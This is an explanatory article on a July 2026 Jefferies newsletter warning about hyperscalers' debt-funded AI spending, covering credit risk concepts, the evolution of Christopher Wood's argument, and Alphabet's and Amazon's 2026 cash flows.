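# Jefferies' July 2026 warning about hyperscaler debt and AI spending

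## What does it mean for a cloud company to carry debt risk?

In late July 2026, the investment bank Jefferies warned in its newsletter *GREED & fear* that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet were borrowing to fund a growing share of their artificial intelligence (AI) spending. It said this was creating credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not pay what it owes. Such companies had issued $194 billion of bonds so far that year, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026), and Jefferies expected investors to question more closely what the money would earn.

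Such a company is usually called a hyperscaler. It runs very large data centres, rents out some of their computing power to other businesses and uses the rest for its own products. The label has no fixed membership, so a spending total for "the hyperscalers" is hard to interpret without knowing which companies it includes. Jefferies' spending figures cover the four companies above. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also counts the software and cloud company Oracle.

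### What the money buys

An AI data centre is a building full of servers, with the networking hardware, cooling systems and grid connections that keep them running, and sometimes a power station. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, cite a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost and the computing equipment for three quarters. This matters to long-term lenders because chips wear out or become outdated sooner than buildings do. The financial data company FactSet (2026) reports that hyperscalers assume their processors will last five to six years, compared with ten years or more for buildings and other physical infrastructure.

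Money spent on long-lived assets like these is capital expenditure, or capex. The company pays upfront, but accountants spread the cost over the asset's life instead of deducting it all at once, as they would with wages or electricity bills. The part deducted from profit each year is called depreciation. A company that pays $6 billion upfront for chips with a six-year life deducts $1 billion from its profit in each of those years. Its profits can therefore look healthy while its cash runs down. Lenders watch cash because interest and repayments come out of it.

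Operating cash flow is the cash that a business brings in from its operations, before capex. A company calculates it by starting with profit, adding back depreciation (an expense that used no cash this year) and removing gains that exist only on paper, such as a rise in the value of shares it holds in other companies. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Alphabet (2026) uses this definition in its quarterly results and notes that free cash flow is not defined by standard US accounting rules, so another company may calculate it slightly differently.

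Free cash flow also excludes dividends, share buybacks, takeovers and the repayment of old bonds, which appear elsewhere in the cash flow statement. A company with zero free cash flow has covered its data centres but still has to find money for these other payments. Free cash flow does account for interest on earlier borrowing, which has already been deducted from operating cash flow.

### Filling the gap

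Suppose a company generates $40 billion of operating cash flow in a year and spends $45 billion on capex. Its free cash flow is minus $5 billion, so it has to get $5 billion from somewhere else.

A cloud company that spends more than it brings in can cover the gap with savings. Large technology companies hold cash and securities that they can sell quickly. Using these savings creates no new debt, but it leaves the company with less protection in a bad year. If the gap recurs every year, the savings will eventually run out.

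The company can cover the gap by selling bonds. If investors buy $5 billion of its bonds at an interest rate of 5%, it owes them $250 million a year and must repay the $5 billion when the bonds mature. That interest is only about 0.6% of its $40 billion in operating cash flow. But five such years in a row would leave the company with $25 billion of debt and a yearly interest bill of $1.25 billion. Interest comes out of operating cash flow, so it makes the next gap slightly wider. Companies can also borrow from banks or from private credit funds, which collect money from pension funds, insurers and other institutions and lend it directly.

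It can sell new shares. A company never has to repay its shareholders, and it can skip a dividend without breaking any promise. The cost falls on the existing owners, who now hold a smaller slice of the business; finance people call this dilution. Aldasoro and colleagues add that the share prices of AI companies swing widely and that the periods when investors will take a large sale of stock are short. For a data centre that earns its money over many years, they argue, bonds, loans and leases have the advantage of spreading the cost over a similar stretch of time. (The argument suits the building better than the chips.)

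A cloud company can also lease data centres. A developer raises the money and builds the data centre, and the cloud company agrees to pay rent for, say, fifteen years. If the invented company leased $5 billion worth of facilities instead of building them, its capex would drop to $40 billion and its free cash flow would be zero. It would appear to have no gap, though it would have committed to years of rent. Until a lease begins, accounting rules keep this binding promise to pay off the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, so it is called an off-balance-sheet commitment.

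A cloud company can also borrow indirectly through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up to own and borrow against one project. In the common arrangement described by the BIS, sponsors put in some of their own money as equity, with the hyperscaler usually taking a minority stake. The SPV borrows the rest, largely from private credit funds and other institutions, and buys or builds the data centre. The hyperscaler then signs a long lease or a long contract for computing capacity, and the SPV uses those payments to service its loans. Because the hyperscaler does not own a majority of the SPV, most of the debt stays out of its own accounts.

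Good sources differ on whether the hyperscaler is liable for that debt. Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree (2025), in a memo asking whether AI is a bubble, writes that the parent company neither owes nor guarantees the SPV's debt, and recalls that SPVs helped to bring down the energy company Enron. Researchers at the BIS write that the hyperscaler may provide various guarantees, and they call the practice "shadow borrowing". Both can be right, because the answer depends on the contract. If the hyperscaler has given no guarantee and can leave the lease early, the SPV's lenders depend on finding another tenant or on what the building and its ageing chips would sell for. If it has given a guarantee or cannot get out of the lease, they depend on the hyperscaler almost as its own bondholders do, and there seems little reason to leave the debt out when assessing the hyperscaler.

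### What a bondholder can win and lose

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explains in *What Are Corporate Bonds?* that a company issuing a bond makes a legal commitment to pay interest and, in most cases, to return the principal, the sum it borrowed. The bondholder owns no part of the company and gets nothing extra, however profitable it becomes. If the company goes bankrupt, bondholders have a claim on its assets ahead of shareholders. Their rank among creditors depends on the terms of the bond. Some bonds are secured by specific property, while others carry only a general claim, and banks, suppliers and pensioners may rank equally with bondholders or ahead of them.

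A lender at 5% receives 5% even if AI turns out to be worth ten times what anyone expects, but may not get all the money back if AI turns out to be worth very little. Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, argues in Marks's memo that when one or two companies take most of the gains, an investor can buy shares in all the competitors and let the winner's gain cover the losses, but a lender to all of them can't. Suppose a lender makes ten loans of $100 each at 5%, and one borrower fails and repays only $40. The lender loses $60 on that loan and collects $45 in interest from the other nine, so it is down $15 for the year.

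O'Leary's reasoning applies most strongly to borrowers whose only business is AI. These include neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, and, in effect, SPVs with a single data centre. Someone who buys an ordinary bond from Alphabet or Amazon is lending to the whole company, including an advertising or retail business that was making money long before the AI boom. Oaktree acknowledges this in its memo, which quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson. Luria thinks debt is the right tool when the borrower has predictable cash flow or an asset that can back the loan, and that shareholders should fund speculative projects. By that test, lending against the same data centre could be sound or unsound depending on who owes the money.

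### Default, downgrade and a wider spread

People use "debt risk" for three different events, and a warning about one of them is easily mistaken for a warning about another.

The most serious risk is default, which happens when the company fails to pay interest or principal on time. A company can also default by breaking a covenant, a condition in the bond contract such as a limit on further borrowing. Default can lead to bankruptcy and leave lenders with permanent losses.

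A lower credit rating is less serious than a default. Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay, from AAA downwards. Bonds rated BBB- or above (Baa3 on Moody's scale) are investment grade, meaning the agencies judge default unlikely. Everything below is high-yield, or "junk". The SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* explains that companies with these ratings typically have to offer higher interest to attract buyers. A downgrade usually leaves the payments on existing bonds unchanged, but it makes new borrowing more expensive and tends to lower the price of existing bonds. Companies most want to avoid falling from BBB- into junk, because many funds and insurers have rules that limit how much junk they may own.

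The mildest and by far the most common event is a fall in a bond's price because its spread has widened. Investors trade bonds among themselves after the first sale, and the price moves while the payments stay fixed, so a lower price means a higher yield, or yearly return to maturity. The SEC gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 that pays $40 a year. It yields 4% to someone who buys it for $1,000, 5.31% at a price of $900, and 2.84% at $1,100.

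The yield on a company's bond is the yield on a government bond of the same maturity plus a credit spread, the extra yield investors want for lending to a company instead. Investors measure the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose government bonds yield 4.2% when the invented company sells its bonds at 5%, a spread of 80 basis points. A year later it needs another $5 billion. Government yields have not changed, but investors now want a spread of 95 basis points, so the new bonds yield 5.15%. The extra 15 basis points add $7.5 million a year to the $250 million in interest the company would owe at 5%, a negligible increase for a company with $40 billion of operating cash flow.

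The higher rate affects the people who bought the first bonds more. Their bonds pay 5%, but new investors can now get 5.15% from the same company, so nobody will pay full price for the old ones. If the old bonds have ten years left, their price falls by a little under 1.2%, a paper loss of about $58 million on the $5 billion. With thirty years left, the loss is about $114 million, because a buyer would be stuck with the lower rate for longer. An investor who has to sell before maturity takes the loss, but one who holds on is repaid in full unless the company defaults. A rise in government yields would lower the price in the same way even if investors' view of the company hadn't changed, so a falling bond price is not in itself evidence of credit trouble.

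Spreads may widen simply because one borrower keeps selling bonds to investors who already own plenty of them, rather than because those investors have begun to fear default. When Meta and Alphabet sold thirty-year bonds in 2025, the yields were at most 100 basis points above those on US government debt, and Marks asked whether such a narrow spread was enough to compensate investors for thirty years of technological uncertainty.

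### Backlog, default insurance and order books

Remaining performance obligations (RPO), or backlog, are revenue that customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. In its quarterly report to the SEC, Alphabet (2026) excludes cancellable contracts from the figure and notes that the timing of the revenue depends partly on its own ability to deliver. A cloud company may therefore have to build data centres before it can collect this money, and its customers must still be able to pay then.

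A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Axios likens it to insurance in *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. At a price of 100 basis points, protection on $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year. The price rises when traders think the borrower has become riskier.

The cover ratio is investors' orders for a new bond divided by the amount sold, so $15 billion of orders for a $5 billion bond give a ratio of three. Investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want, so the ratio is more informative when compared with the ratio from the same borrower's previous sale.

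## What did Jefferies say in July 2026?

Christopher Wood, Jefferies' global head of equity strategy, wrote the July warning. He works in Hong Kong and writes the weekly newsletter *GREED & fear*. *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks*, published by the Indian news agency ANI on 24 July, attributed the argument to a "Jefferies report" and did not mention him. *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026), published four days later by IANS, another Indian news agency, names him. Wood refers to himself by the newsletter's title, so "it seems to GREED & fear" means "it seems to Wood".

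He worked for *The Economist* from 1984 to 1994 and has come first among equity strategists in the Asiamoney polls 18 times since 1996, according to Money Maze Podcast's *Chris Wood*. Fortune's *Networking Lunch* (2025), the programme note for a conference talk, credits him with spotting the dot-com boom, Japan's credit bubble and the US housing bubble. The list leaves out any warnings that proved wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often he is right.

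### A strategist's newsletter

As an equity strategist, Wood advises investors on which stock markets and industries to own, whereas a rating agency judges only the risk that a borrower won't pay. He can be right about a fall in share prices even if every borrower pays on time. In the same week as his note, Moody's analysts wrote that "credit metrics are still very strong for most of these companies", Axios reported, but added that heavy borrowing was visibly changing the companies' balance sheets. The two views are compatible because Moody's was describing the companies' present strength, while Wood was describing where he thought they were heading.

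Headlines usually attribute the warning to Jefferies, but the newsletter gives Wood's view, not a house forecast, meaning a view that the bank adopts as an institution. Jefferies employs several strategists and economists, who publish under their own names. A bulletin by Zervos, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *JefMacro Weekly*, lists Wood beside the bank's chief market strategist, a US economist and another global equity strategist, and labels his preference for markets outside the United States as the view of *GREED & fear*.

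Jefferies provides its research to clients and, on its *Global Research & Strategy* page, asks anyone who wants access to contact a company representative. The public record of the July note therefore consists of press reports, which mix Wood's sentences with reporters' paraphrases. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* has the same spending figures as ANI's report and the same figures for the use of Chinese models as IANS's. All three appear to describe the same issue of the newsletter, though each quotes different parts of it.

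### The argument

Wood put the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at about $695 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027, an increase of about 25%. Alphabet had just raised its 2026 plan by $15 billion, and the other three were about to report their results. Wood wrote that investors' questioning of the returns on this spending "has now begun" and "could well intensify" as they did so.

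The next step is the shift from cash to debt. According to ANI, Wood said that the $194 billion of bonds had made the hyperscalers the largest issuer in the US investment-grade market. Livewire Markets' *Watching hyperscaler debt* traces that figure to Dealogic and Goldman Sachs. Spreads on the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had widened, but ANI did not report by how much.

Wood then turned to the backlog (RPO) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, which came to about $2.1 trillion at the end of March 2026, up 184% in a year. (The spending figures cover Meta instead of Oracle.) Investors had mostly taken the backlog as proof that customers wanted the new data centres. Wood suggested that they might start to see it as a credit risk, since the customers might not be able to pay. He also cited a widely shared blog post that compared the customers' commitments to the property lending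 that went wrong in 2008.

Wood, quoted in Open Magazine, said investors can no longer assume that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will ever be profitable. He blamed an "ongoing collapse in token pricing". Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Poor returns create a credit risk because companies that cannot make money from their models may be unable to pay for the computing power they have ordered. The cloud companies would then have to service their new debt from their other businesses.

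He concluded that the most likely long-run outcome "in market terms" would be "massive capital destruction in the US", with market share going to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download and run. He wrote that this had always been his base case.

A company can destroy capital without defaulting on its debt. Suppose it spends $100 billion on data centres, $30 billion of it borrowed, and the business it builds is worth only $40 billion. The investment has destroyed $60 billion of capital, and the company's shares will probably fall. Its bondholders can still get their $30 billion back, more easily if the company also owns a profitable search engine or online shop.

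The argument is stronger about shares than about bonds. Shareholders lose if the data centres earn less than they cost, but bondholders of the four companies lose only if the customers fail and the rest of the business cannot cover the debt. The July press accounts do not address that second condition. The point about token prices is also incomplete as reported, because a seller whose price halves can still make money if its costs fall faster or it sells far more.

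The July note covered more than the news agencies reported. According to *This is nuts. When's the crash?*, published on the *Financial Times*'s finance blog, FT Alphaville, the note also discussed default risk and the data centre leases that keep much of the debt off the balance sheet. Wood also argued that the companies' profits looked better than they were because they were counting paper gains on their investments, booking sales of computing power upfront and setting depreciation unrealistically low.

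### What Wood conceded

Judging by the press accounts, Wood discussed default risk but did not forecast that any of the four companies would default. The accounts contain no date or probability for a missed payment, and no prediction of a downgrade. Of the three events that people call debt risk, he could point to only the mildest, a widening of spreads.

ANI reported that Wood still regarded AI as a long-term growth theme and expected demand for computing power to keep rising, even if investors became choosier about the pace and financing of the spending. He was unsure which hyperscalers would eventually profit. Earlier that month he had written more bluntly that he had "no idea which of the hyperscalers, if any" would do so, according to Outlook Money's *Jefferies’ Christopher Wood Sees India As A Potential Winner*. In the same article, he said he did not think the AI investment cycle was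 over.

Wood had explained in the spring how rising demand could go together with poor returns. He expected AI to turn out "much more like the capex-intensive airline industry" than like the internet businesses in which one winner takes most of the market. Airlines carry far more passengers than they did decades ago, but they have to keep buying expensive aircraft and competition holds down fares, so much of the benefit goes to travellers and aircraft makers. If AI models are similarly interchangeable, heavy use of them does not guarantee profit for whoever paid for the data centres. One of the main disagreements between Wood and the companies is whether the models are interchangeable.

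### From returns to credit

In November 2025, Wood's complaint was about returns. At a Fortune conference in Kuala Lumpur, he described an "AI capex arms race" that had begun when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2023. *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble* (Austin, 2025) reports that he said nearly all the profit so far had gone to infrastructure suppliers and that it was "completely unclear" who would make money from the capex. He argued that the big technology companies used to need few physical assets and each had its own market, but now they were all buying expensive equipment to compete in the same one. He thought a bust was almost inevitable but gave no date. Austin's account of the talk does not mention debt.

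By February, Wood had added debt to his argument. He said he had held back from calling AI a bubble for three years because companies had paid for most of the capex in cash, but the growth of private credit was now changing this. *GREED & fear* cited BIS estimates of more than $200 billion in private loans to AI-related companies, which could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. He was also wary of securitisation, in which a lender or owner packages the income from data centres into bonds and sells them to investors. Estimates put these sales at $30–40 billion in each of 2026 and 2027, up from about $27 billion in 2025, and Wood doubted that the surge would end well. But at this stage he thought the real financial danger lay with companies that had relied on borrowing to build, as ANI reported on 13 February in *AI Capex Returns Questioned as Big Tech Leadership Weakens*. His concern about the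 hyperscalers was that they were losing their leadership of the stock market.

In an issue titled "The mother of all capex cycles", Wood moved on to the hyperscalers' own cash. He must have published it on 1 May 2026 or shortly before, because the Tribune's *Tech giants ramp up AI spending, but returns remain uncertain* dates ANI's story about it 1 May, and Asianet Newsable's *Jefferies* (2026) confirms the year. The hyperscalers' capex had taken 41% of their operating cash flow in 2023, and he projected 92% for 2026. He feared "a sudden realisation by hyperscalers, or investors" that they had built too much.

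In late June, Wood saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing" but warned of a "sudden unwillingness to fund these investments", according to The Tribune's *Jefferies warns AI malinvestment, not chip supply, will end current tech cycle*. Circular deals, such as the chipmaker Nvidia financing OpenAI so that OpenAI could buy its chips, would make a sudden stop in funding worse. A week later, in ANI's story of 5 July, he predicted that the boom would end when markets pushed back against poor returns, before the hyperscalers chose to cut their spending. The Tribune's *AI capex cycle likely to end with market pushback, not spending cuts* reports that he counted $144 billion of bonds from the four companies so far that year, against $83 billion in all of 2025. That month he also cited Moody's estimate that leading hyperscalers had promised $662 billion for data centre leases that were not yet on their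 balance sheets.

Most parts of the warning were in place before 24 July. Between February and July, the borrowing that worried Wood spread from private credit and specialist builders to the hyperscalers. He had earlier given payment in cash as his reason for not calling AI a bubble, so this was a change by his own standard.

Wood was much vaguer about timing. In February he wrote that the questioning of returns "has only just started", and in July that it "has now begun". Announcing the same start twice in five months makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. He also wrote in July that the key issue had always been when the market would start to worry. Nobody has a reliable method for predicting that, so his vagueness is partly excusable.

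Wood returned to the subject in a quarterly report in October. The fullest public account is in Chinese, by 龙 (Long Yue), in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”* ("Jefferies warns of a '2008 moment'"), on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. By then the backlog of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had reached $2.34 trillion. About half of it came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Wood pointed out that neither was profitable. He thought the cloud companies were in effect giving these two customers large unsecured loans. He said spreads for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had widened by 13 to 16 basis points since early June. He expected a major reset fairly soon and thought that lenders, more than shareholders, would decide when it came.

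"Massive capital destruction" was still his most likely long-run outcome. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, confirms this in English, citing a Bloomberg report of 9 October. His figures had grown over the year:

| Date of report | Capex estimate for 2026 | Capex estimate for 2027 | Bonds issued so far in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | about $700 billion | about $800 billion | not reported |
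| 5 July | not reported | not reported | $144 billion (four companies) |
| 24 July | $695 billion | $870 billion | $194 billion ("hyperscalers") |
| October | $723 billion | $993 billion | $229 billion (five companies) |

The two July bond counts cover different groups of companies, so the $50 billion difference between them does not measure three weeks of borrowing. The July and October capex estimates do cover the same four companies, and the estimate for 2027 rose by $123 billion in under three months, even as investors were asking about returns.

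### Own the suppliers

According to Long, Wood has advised investors since 2023 to own the companies that sell equipment to the hyperscalers and to avoid the hyperscalers themselves. He calls the suppliers the "picks and shovels" of AI, after the merchants who made money from a gold rush whether or not their customers found gold.

He has changed his mind about which suppliers to own. By November 2025 he had sold his Nvidia shares, because after a fivefold gain he thought the price already reflected extraordinary expectations. In June 2026 he added the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia to his global portfolio, at 4% each, and increased its holding in Samsung Electronics. He relied on the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper to use, total consumption of it may rise. By this reasoning, cheaper tokens would increase AI use and therefore demand for memory chips, even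 though he thinks the same fall in prices could ruin the model developers.

This advice works for as long as the AI spending continues, but Wood himself expects the spending to end badly. If lenders stop financing data centres, the hyperscalers will order fewer chips, and the suppliers will lose sales. IANS noted in its story about Wood's warning that South Korea's main share index fell by nearly 11% on 28 July, with Samsung and SK Hynix among the biggest losers. One day's trading doesn't show whether the advice was good, but investors' doubts about AI spending evidently hurt the suppliers too.

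He has also described the boom as a transfer of wealth from the hyperscalers to North Asia, where many of the chipmakers are. The combined value of the Korean and Taiwanese stock markets rose about 206%, from $3.2 trillion at the start of 2023 to $9.8 trillion by July 2026. But hyperscaler shareholders also became much richer over that period, with shares in the four companies gaining 180% even after falling 8.7% since late May.

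### A bear on the payroll

FT Alphaville was unimpressed by Wood's note, calling it a "sum of all fears" in an "easily ignorable package". It suggested that investment banks gain from employing "a few people on payroll who talk up a bear case", an argument that prices will fall. Clients who take them seriously may want protection against a crash, such as options or credit default swaps, and banks earn money by selling it. The blog added that most of the bank's other analysts keep their jobs by going along with the prevailing mood.

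A bank can profit from publishing a bear and a bull at the same time, so a gloomy newsletter is little evidence that Jefferies itself is alarmed. Jefferies' earnings from selling protection are also no reason to think that Wood has his facts wrong, since the companies report their capex and backlog, and anyone can count their bonds. The optimists may have incentives too, as the blog's remark about the other analysts implies.

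FT Alphaville also raised the possibility that Wall Street's gloomier tone merely reflected the fall in technology shares that July. That explanation does not fit Wood well, because he had been making the case about returns since at least the previous November and about debt since February, but it may fit some of the people who had come to agree with him. The blog said scepticism about AI was starting to feel like the consensus, and that Wood's note closely resembled the work of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the technology industry who had recently spoken at Jefferies' offices. Agreement among sceptics who read and quote one another is weaker evidence than agreement they reach independently.

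## Why do such profitable companies need to borrow?

On 22 July 2026, two days before ANI published its story about the Jefferies warning, Alphabet reported net income of $112.2 billion for April to June, the largest quarterly profit in its history. In the same three months, its operations brought in $39.1 billion of cash and it spent $44.9 billion on capex, which left free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion. Profit and free cash flow differed so widely because much of the profit was not received in cash and most of the capex will be deducted from profit in later years.

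### Profit without cash

Most of the profit came from shares Alphabet owns in other companies. Their value rose by $99.0 billion during the quarter, and accounting rules count such gains as income even when the owner sells nothing. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the SEC, attributes only $0.3 billion of the gain to shares the company sold. About $21.4 billion came mainly from SpaceX, a rocket company whose shares have a market price, and $77.4 billion came from stakes in private companies. The filing doesn't name the most important of these, but Roytburg's *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (2026) identifies it as the AI developer Anthropic.

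A private company has no daily share price, so Alphabet generally carries a stake in one at cost until the company sells similar shares to somebody else. Alphabet then revalues its stake at the new price. When an investor pays a high price for new Anthropic shares, Alphabet's reported profit therefore rises, but the money goes to Anthropic. Alphabet postpones most of the tax on the gain until it sells its stake.

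According to Roytburg, the quarter's paper gain was $77.1 billion after tax, or $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 earnings per share. Without it, Alphabet would still have earned about $35 billion, up from $28.2 billion a year earlier. The gain explains why the profit was so large, but Alphabet still ended the quarter with less cash than it needed for its data centres.

Depreciation explains the rest. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on capex but deducted only $13.6 billion of depreciation from its profit. The amounts differ partly because depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its life, and partly because it starts only when a building or server is ready for use, which can be years after Alphabet begins paying for it. These costs will eventually reduce reported profit. In the third quarter, depreciation was already 49% higher than a year earlier, according to *Alphabet's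 free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

Even capex lags behind Alphabet's purchases, because suppliers give it time to pay. At the end of June, Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment already on its books, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier, which it will pay in later quarters.

### Did Alphabet have to raise the money?

Alphabet raised $49.6 billion from shares and $20.3 billion from notes, a form of bond, in the second quarter, according to BTW Media. The total was about twelve times its free cash flow deficit for the quarter.

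In the share sale, Alphabet sold $20.5 billion of ordinary shares to the public and $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. It raised another $19 billion from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend of 6.25% until it turns into ordinary shares. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the June sale higher, at $84.8 billion. That figure appears to include shares that Alphabet had arranged to sell later, under a separate programme of up to $40 billion that it had not used by the end of June.

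Alphabet's notes that quarter were in euros, Canadian dollars and yen, at average interest rates of 3.90%, 4.35% and 2.65%, all well below the 6.25% on the preferred stock. Alphabet was therefore not simply looking for the lowest fixed payment. On the July earnings call, its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said it had turned to shareholders to keep its balance sheet strong (Alphabet, 2026). She said the company pays for investment first from operating cash flow and then from debt, which had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year. Raising money from shareholders helps bondholders, because shareholders' money absorbs losses first. The dilution was small, as the ordinary shares sold in June increased the total by about 0.7%.

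Alphabet also reported $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, but $80.0 billion of this was SpaceX stock that it could not yet sell. Excluding all shares, it had about $155 billion in cash, bonds and similar investments, up from about $121 billion at the end of 2025. This increase suggests that it was not struggling to pay its bills.

Alphabet's cash flow statement for those six months explains where the money went:

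| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 |
| Sale of stakes in its own subsidiaries | 3.8 |
| Capex | −80.6 |
| Takeovers and related purchases | −33.7 |
| Stakes in private companies and similar investments, net | −20.4 |
| Dividends, payments on employee share awards and other items | −19.5 |
| **Shortfall before outside money** | **−65.5** |
| New shares | 49.6 |
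| New debt, less repayments | 51.0 |
| **Added to savings** | **35.0** |

Alphabet's cash from operations covered its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, with $4.3 billion left over. The shortfall arose because it also bought the cybersecurity company Wiz for $29.5 billion and the energy and data centre developer Intersect for $5.9 billion, and put more money into private companies. This happened even though Alphabet spent nothing on share buybacks, compared with $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

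If Alphabet had raised no outside money, it could still have paid for everything it did in the first half and ended June with about $55 billion of savings, excluding the shares it owns. But almost nothing would be left by December, even without another takeover, assuming that it spends the middle of its planned range for the year, that the fourth quarter brings in as much cash as the third, and that dividends and employee share awards cost about what they did before. It might then have been able to sell some SpaceX shares, at whatever price the market offered for a very large block.

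Alphabet could therefore choose whether to borrow in the second quarter, and perhaps throughout 2026. It will have much less choice in 2027 if it wants to keep building at this pace. Borrowing early also protects a company from having to raise money when investors are nervous, which is the situation Wood had been warning about.

Alphabet could build less, though its contracts make that harder. At the end of June it had $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, of which it classed $200.7 billion as short-term. Its operating cash flow over the previous twelve months was $185.7 billion. The commitments are not directly comparable with that figure, because some are for energy, content and goods for resale, and payments for those are deducted in calculating operating cash flow. But most relate to technical infrastructure and inventory. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo,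 2026) reports that the third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031.

The twelve-month figures look healthier than the quarterly ones. Free cash flow over the year to June was $53.3 billion, mainly because Alphabet generated about $49 billion in the second half of 2025. Lenders often prefer a twelve-month total because a tax bill or a late customer payment can distort a single quarter. But when capex doubles in a year, the total includes earlier quarters when the company was spending much less.

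### A larger plan

Alphabet raised its 2026 capex plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion with its July results. According to S&P Global (2026), analysts had expected about $187.8 billion on average, which was already near the top of the old range. The midpoint of the new range was about $12 billion above that estimate.

Ashkenazi attributed the increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity. If servers and buildings arrive sooner than planned, Alphabet has to pay for them sooner, and some of the extra spending in 2026 could be money it would otherwise have spent in 2027. But Alphabet also repeated that it expected capex to rise significantly in 2027, so bringing purchases forward has evidently not left it with less to buy.

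She also told analysts that demand for computing power was growing faster than Alphabet could add capacity. "We're still in a supply-constrained environment," she said, in a remark also reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). About 60% of the quarter's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. She said Alphabet would keep investing as long as it saw an attractive return.

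A shortage of computing power is good evidence that customers want it at today's prices. It is weaker evidence about the return on new data centres, because one ordered now has to earn money for years after the shortage ends. The shortage also costs Alphabet money. Ashkenazi said that from the third quarter the company would rent more computing capacity from other firms while it built its own, and warned that this would reduce profit margins. Chief executive Sundar Pichai defended the expense as a way to keep large customers, whose contracts would bring in far more over several years than the rented capacity cost over a few months. This rent is a running cost, so it lowers operating cash flow and leaves capex unchanged.

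### The gap in the third quarter

Alphabet's free cash flow fell further in the third quarter, to minus $9.1 billion. Its operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, but operating cash flow fell 13%, to $42.3 billion. Rijo traces that fall mainly to working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day business, such as unsold goods and bills customers have not yet paid. Changes in working capital absorbed $17.4 billion, whereas a year earlier they had released $3.8 billion.

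Some of that money went on AI hardware that is not counted as capex. Alphabet has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers to install in their own data centres. It counts the cost of each system as inventory until delivery, and inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Ashkenazi said in July that the company builds these systems ahead of sales and expects to record most of the revenue from existing agreements in 2027. Part of the fall in operating cash flow should therefore reverse if customers take delivery and pay.

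In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded a paper loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, and its net income fell from $35.0 billion to $26.5 billion even though its operations earned more. Neither this loss nor the previous quarter's paper gain changed how much cash the company had.

Alphabet again raised several times what it needed to fill the gap, selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares. Ashkenazi had said in July that the company did not plan to sell more shares, except through the programme set up to cover taxes on employees' shares. If the $12.4 billion came from that programme, Alphabet raised about as much through it in three months as it had paid out on employee share awards in the previous six.

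Alphabet's operating cash flow still covered 82% of the quarter's capex. The technology analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, therefore overstated the change when he wrote that the company was now funding its AI building "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". He is more convincing when he says that the problem, at least for now, is how to pay for the data centres rather than weak demand.

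Alphabet's trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell from $53.3 billion in June to $19.7 billion in September, because a weak quarter replaced a strong one from 2025. The full-year figure will probably be negative. Alphabet spent $132.0 billion on capex in the first nine months, so it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. It would need at least $68 billion of operating cash flow that quarter to avoid a deficit for 2026, and it has not come close to that in any quarter this year.

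Amazon's gap was much wider. Its operations generated almost the same amount of cash as Alphabet's in the third quarter, but it spent half as much again on property and equipment:

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, first | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion | 78% |
| Alphabet, second | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion | 115% |
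| Alphabet, third | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 121% |
| Amazon, third | $42.4 billion | $77.3 billion | −$34.9 billion | 182% |

The Amazon figure for free cash flow is a simple subtraction. Amazon's own measure also counts money from equipment sales and incentives, which makes the deficit slightly smaller. Amazon earns much of its cash in the holiday season, so the third quarter is not typical of its year. Even so, a deficit of $34.9 billion in three months is too large to attribute to seasonal timing.

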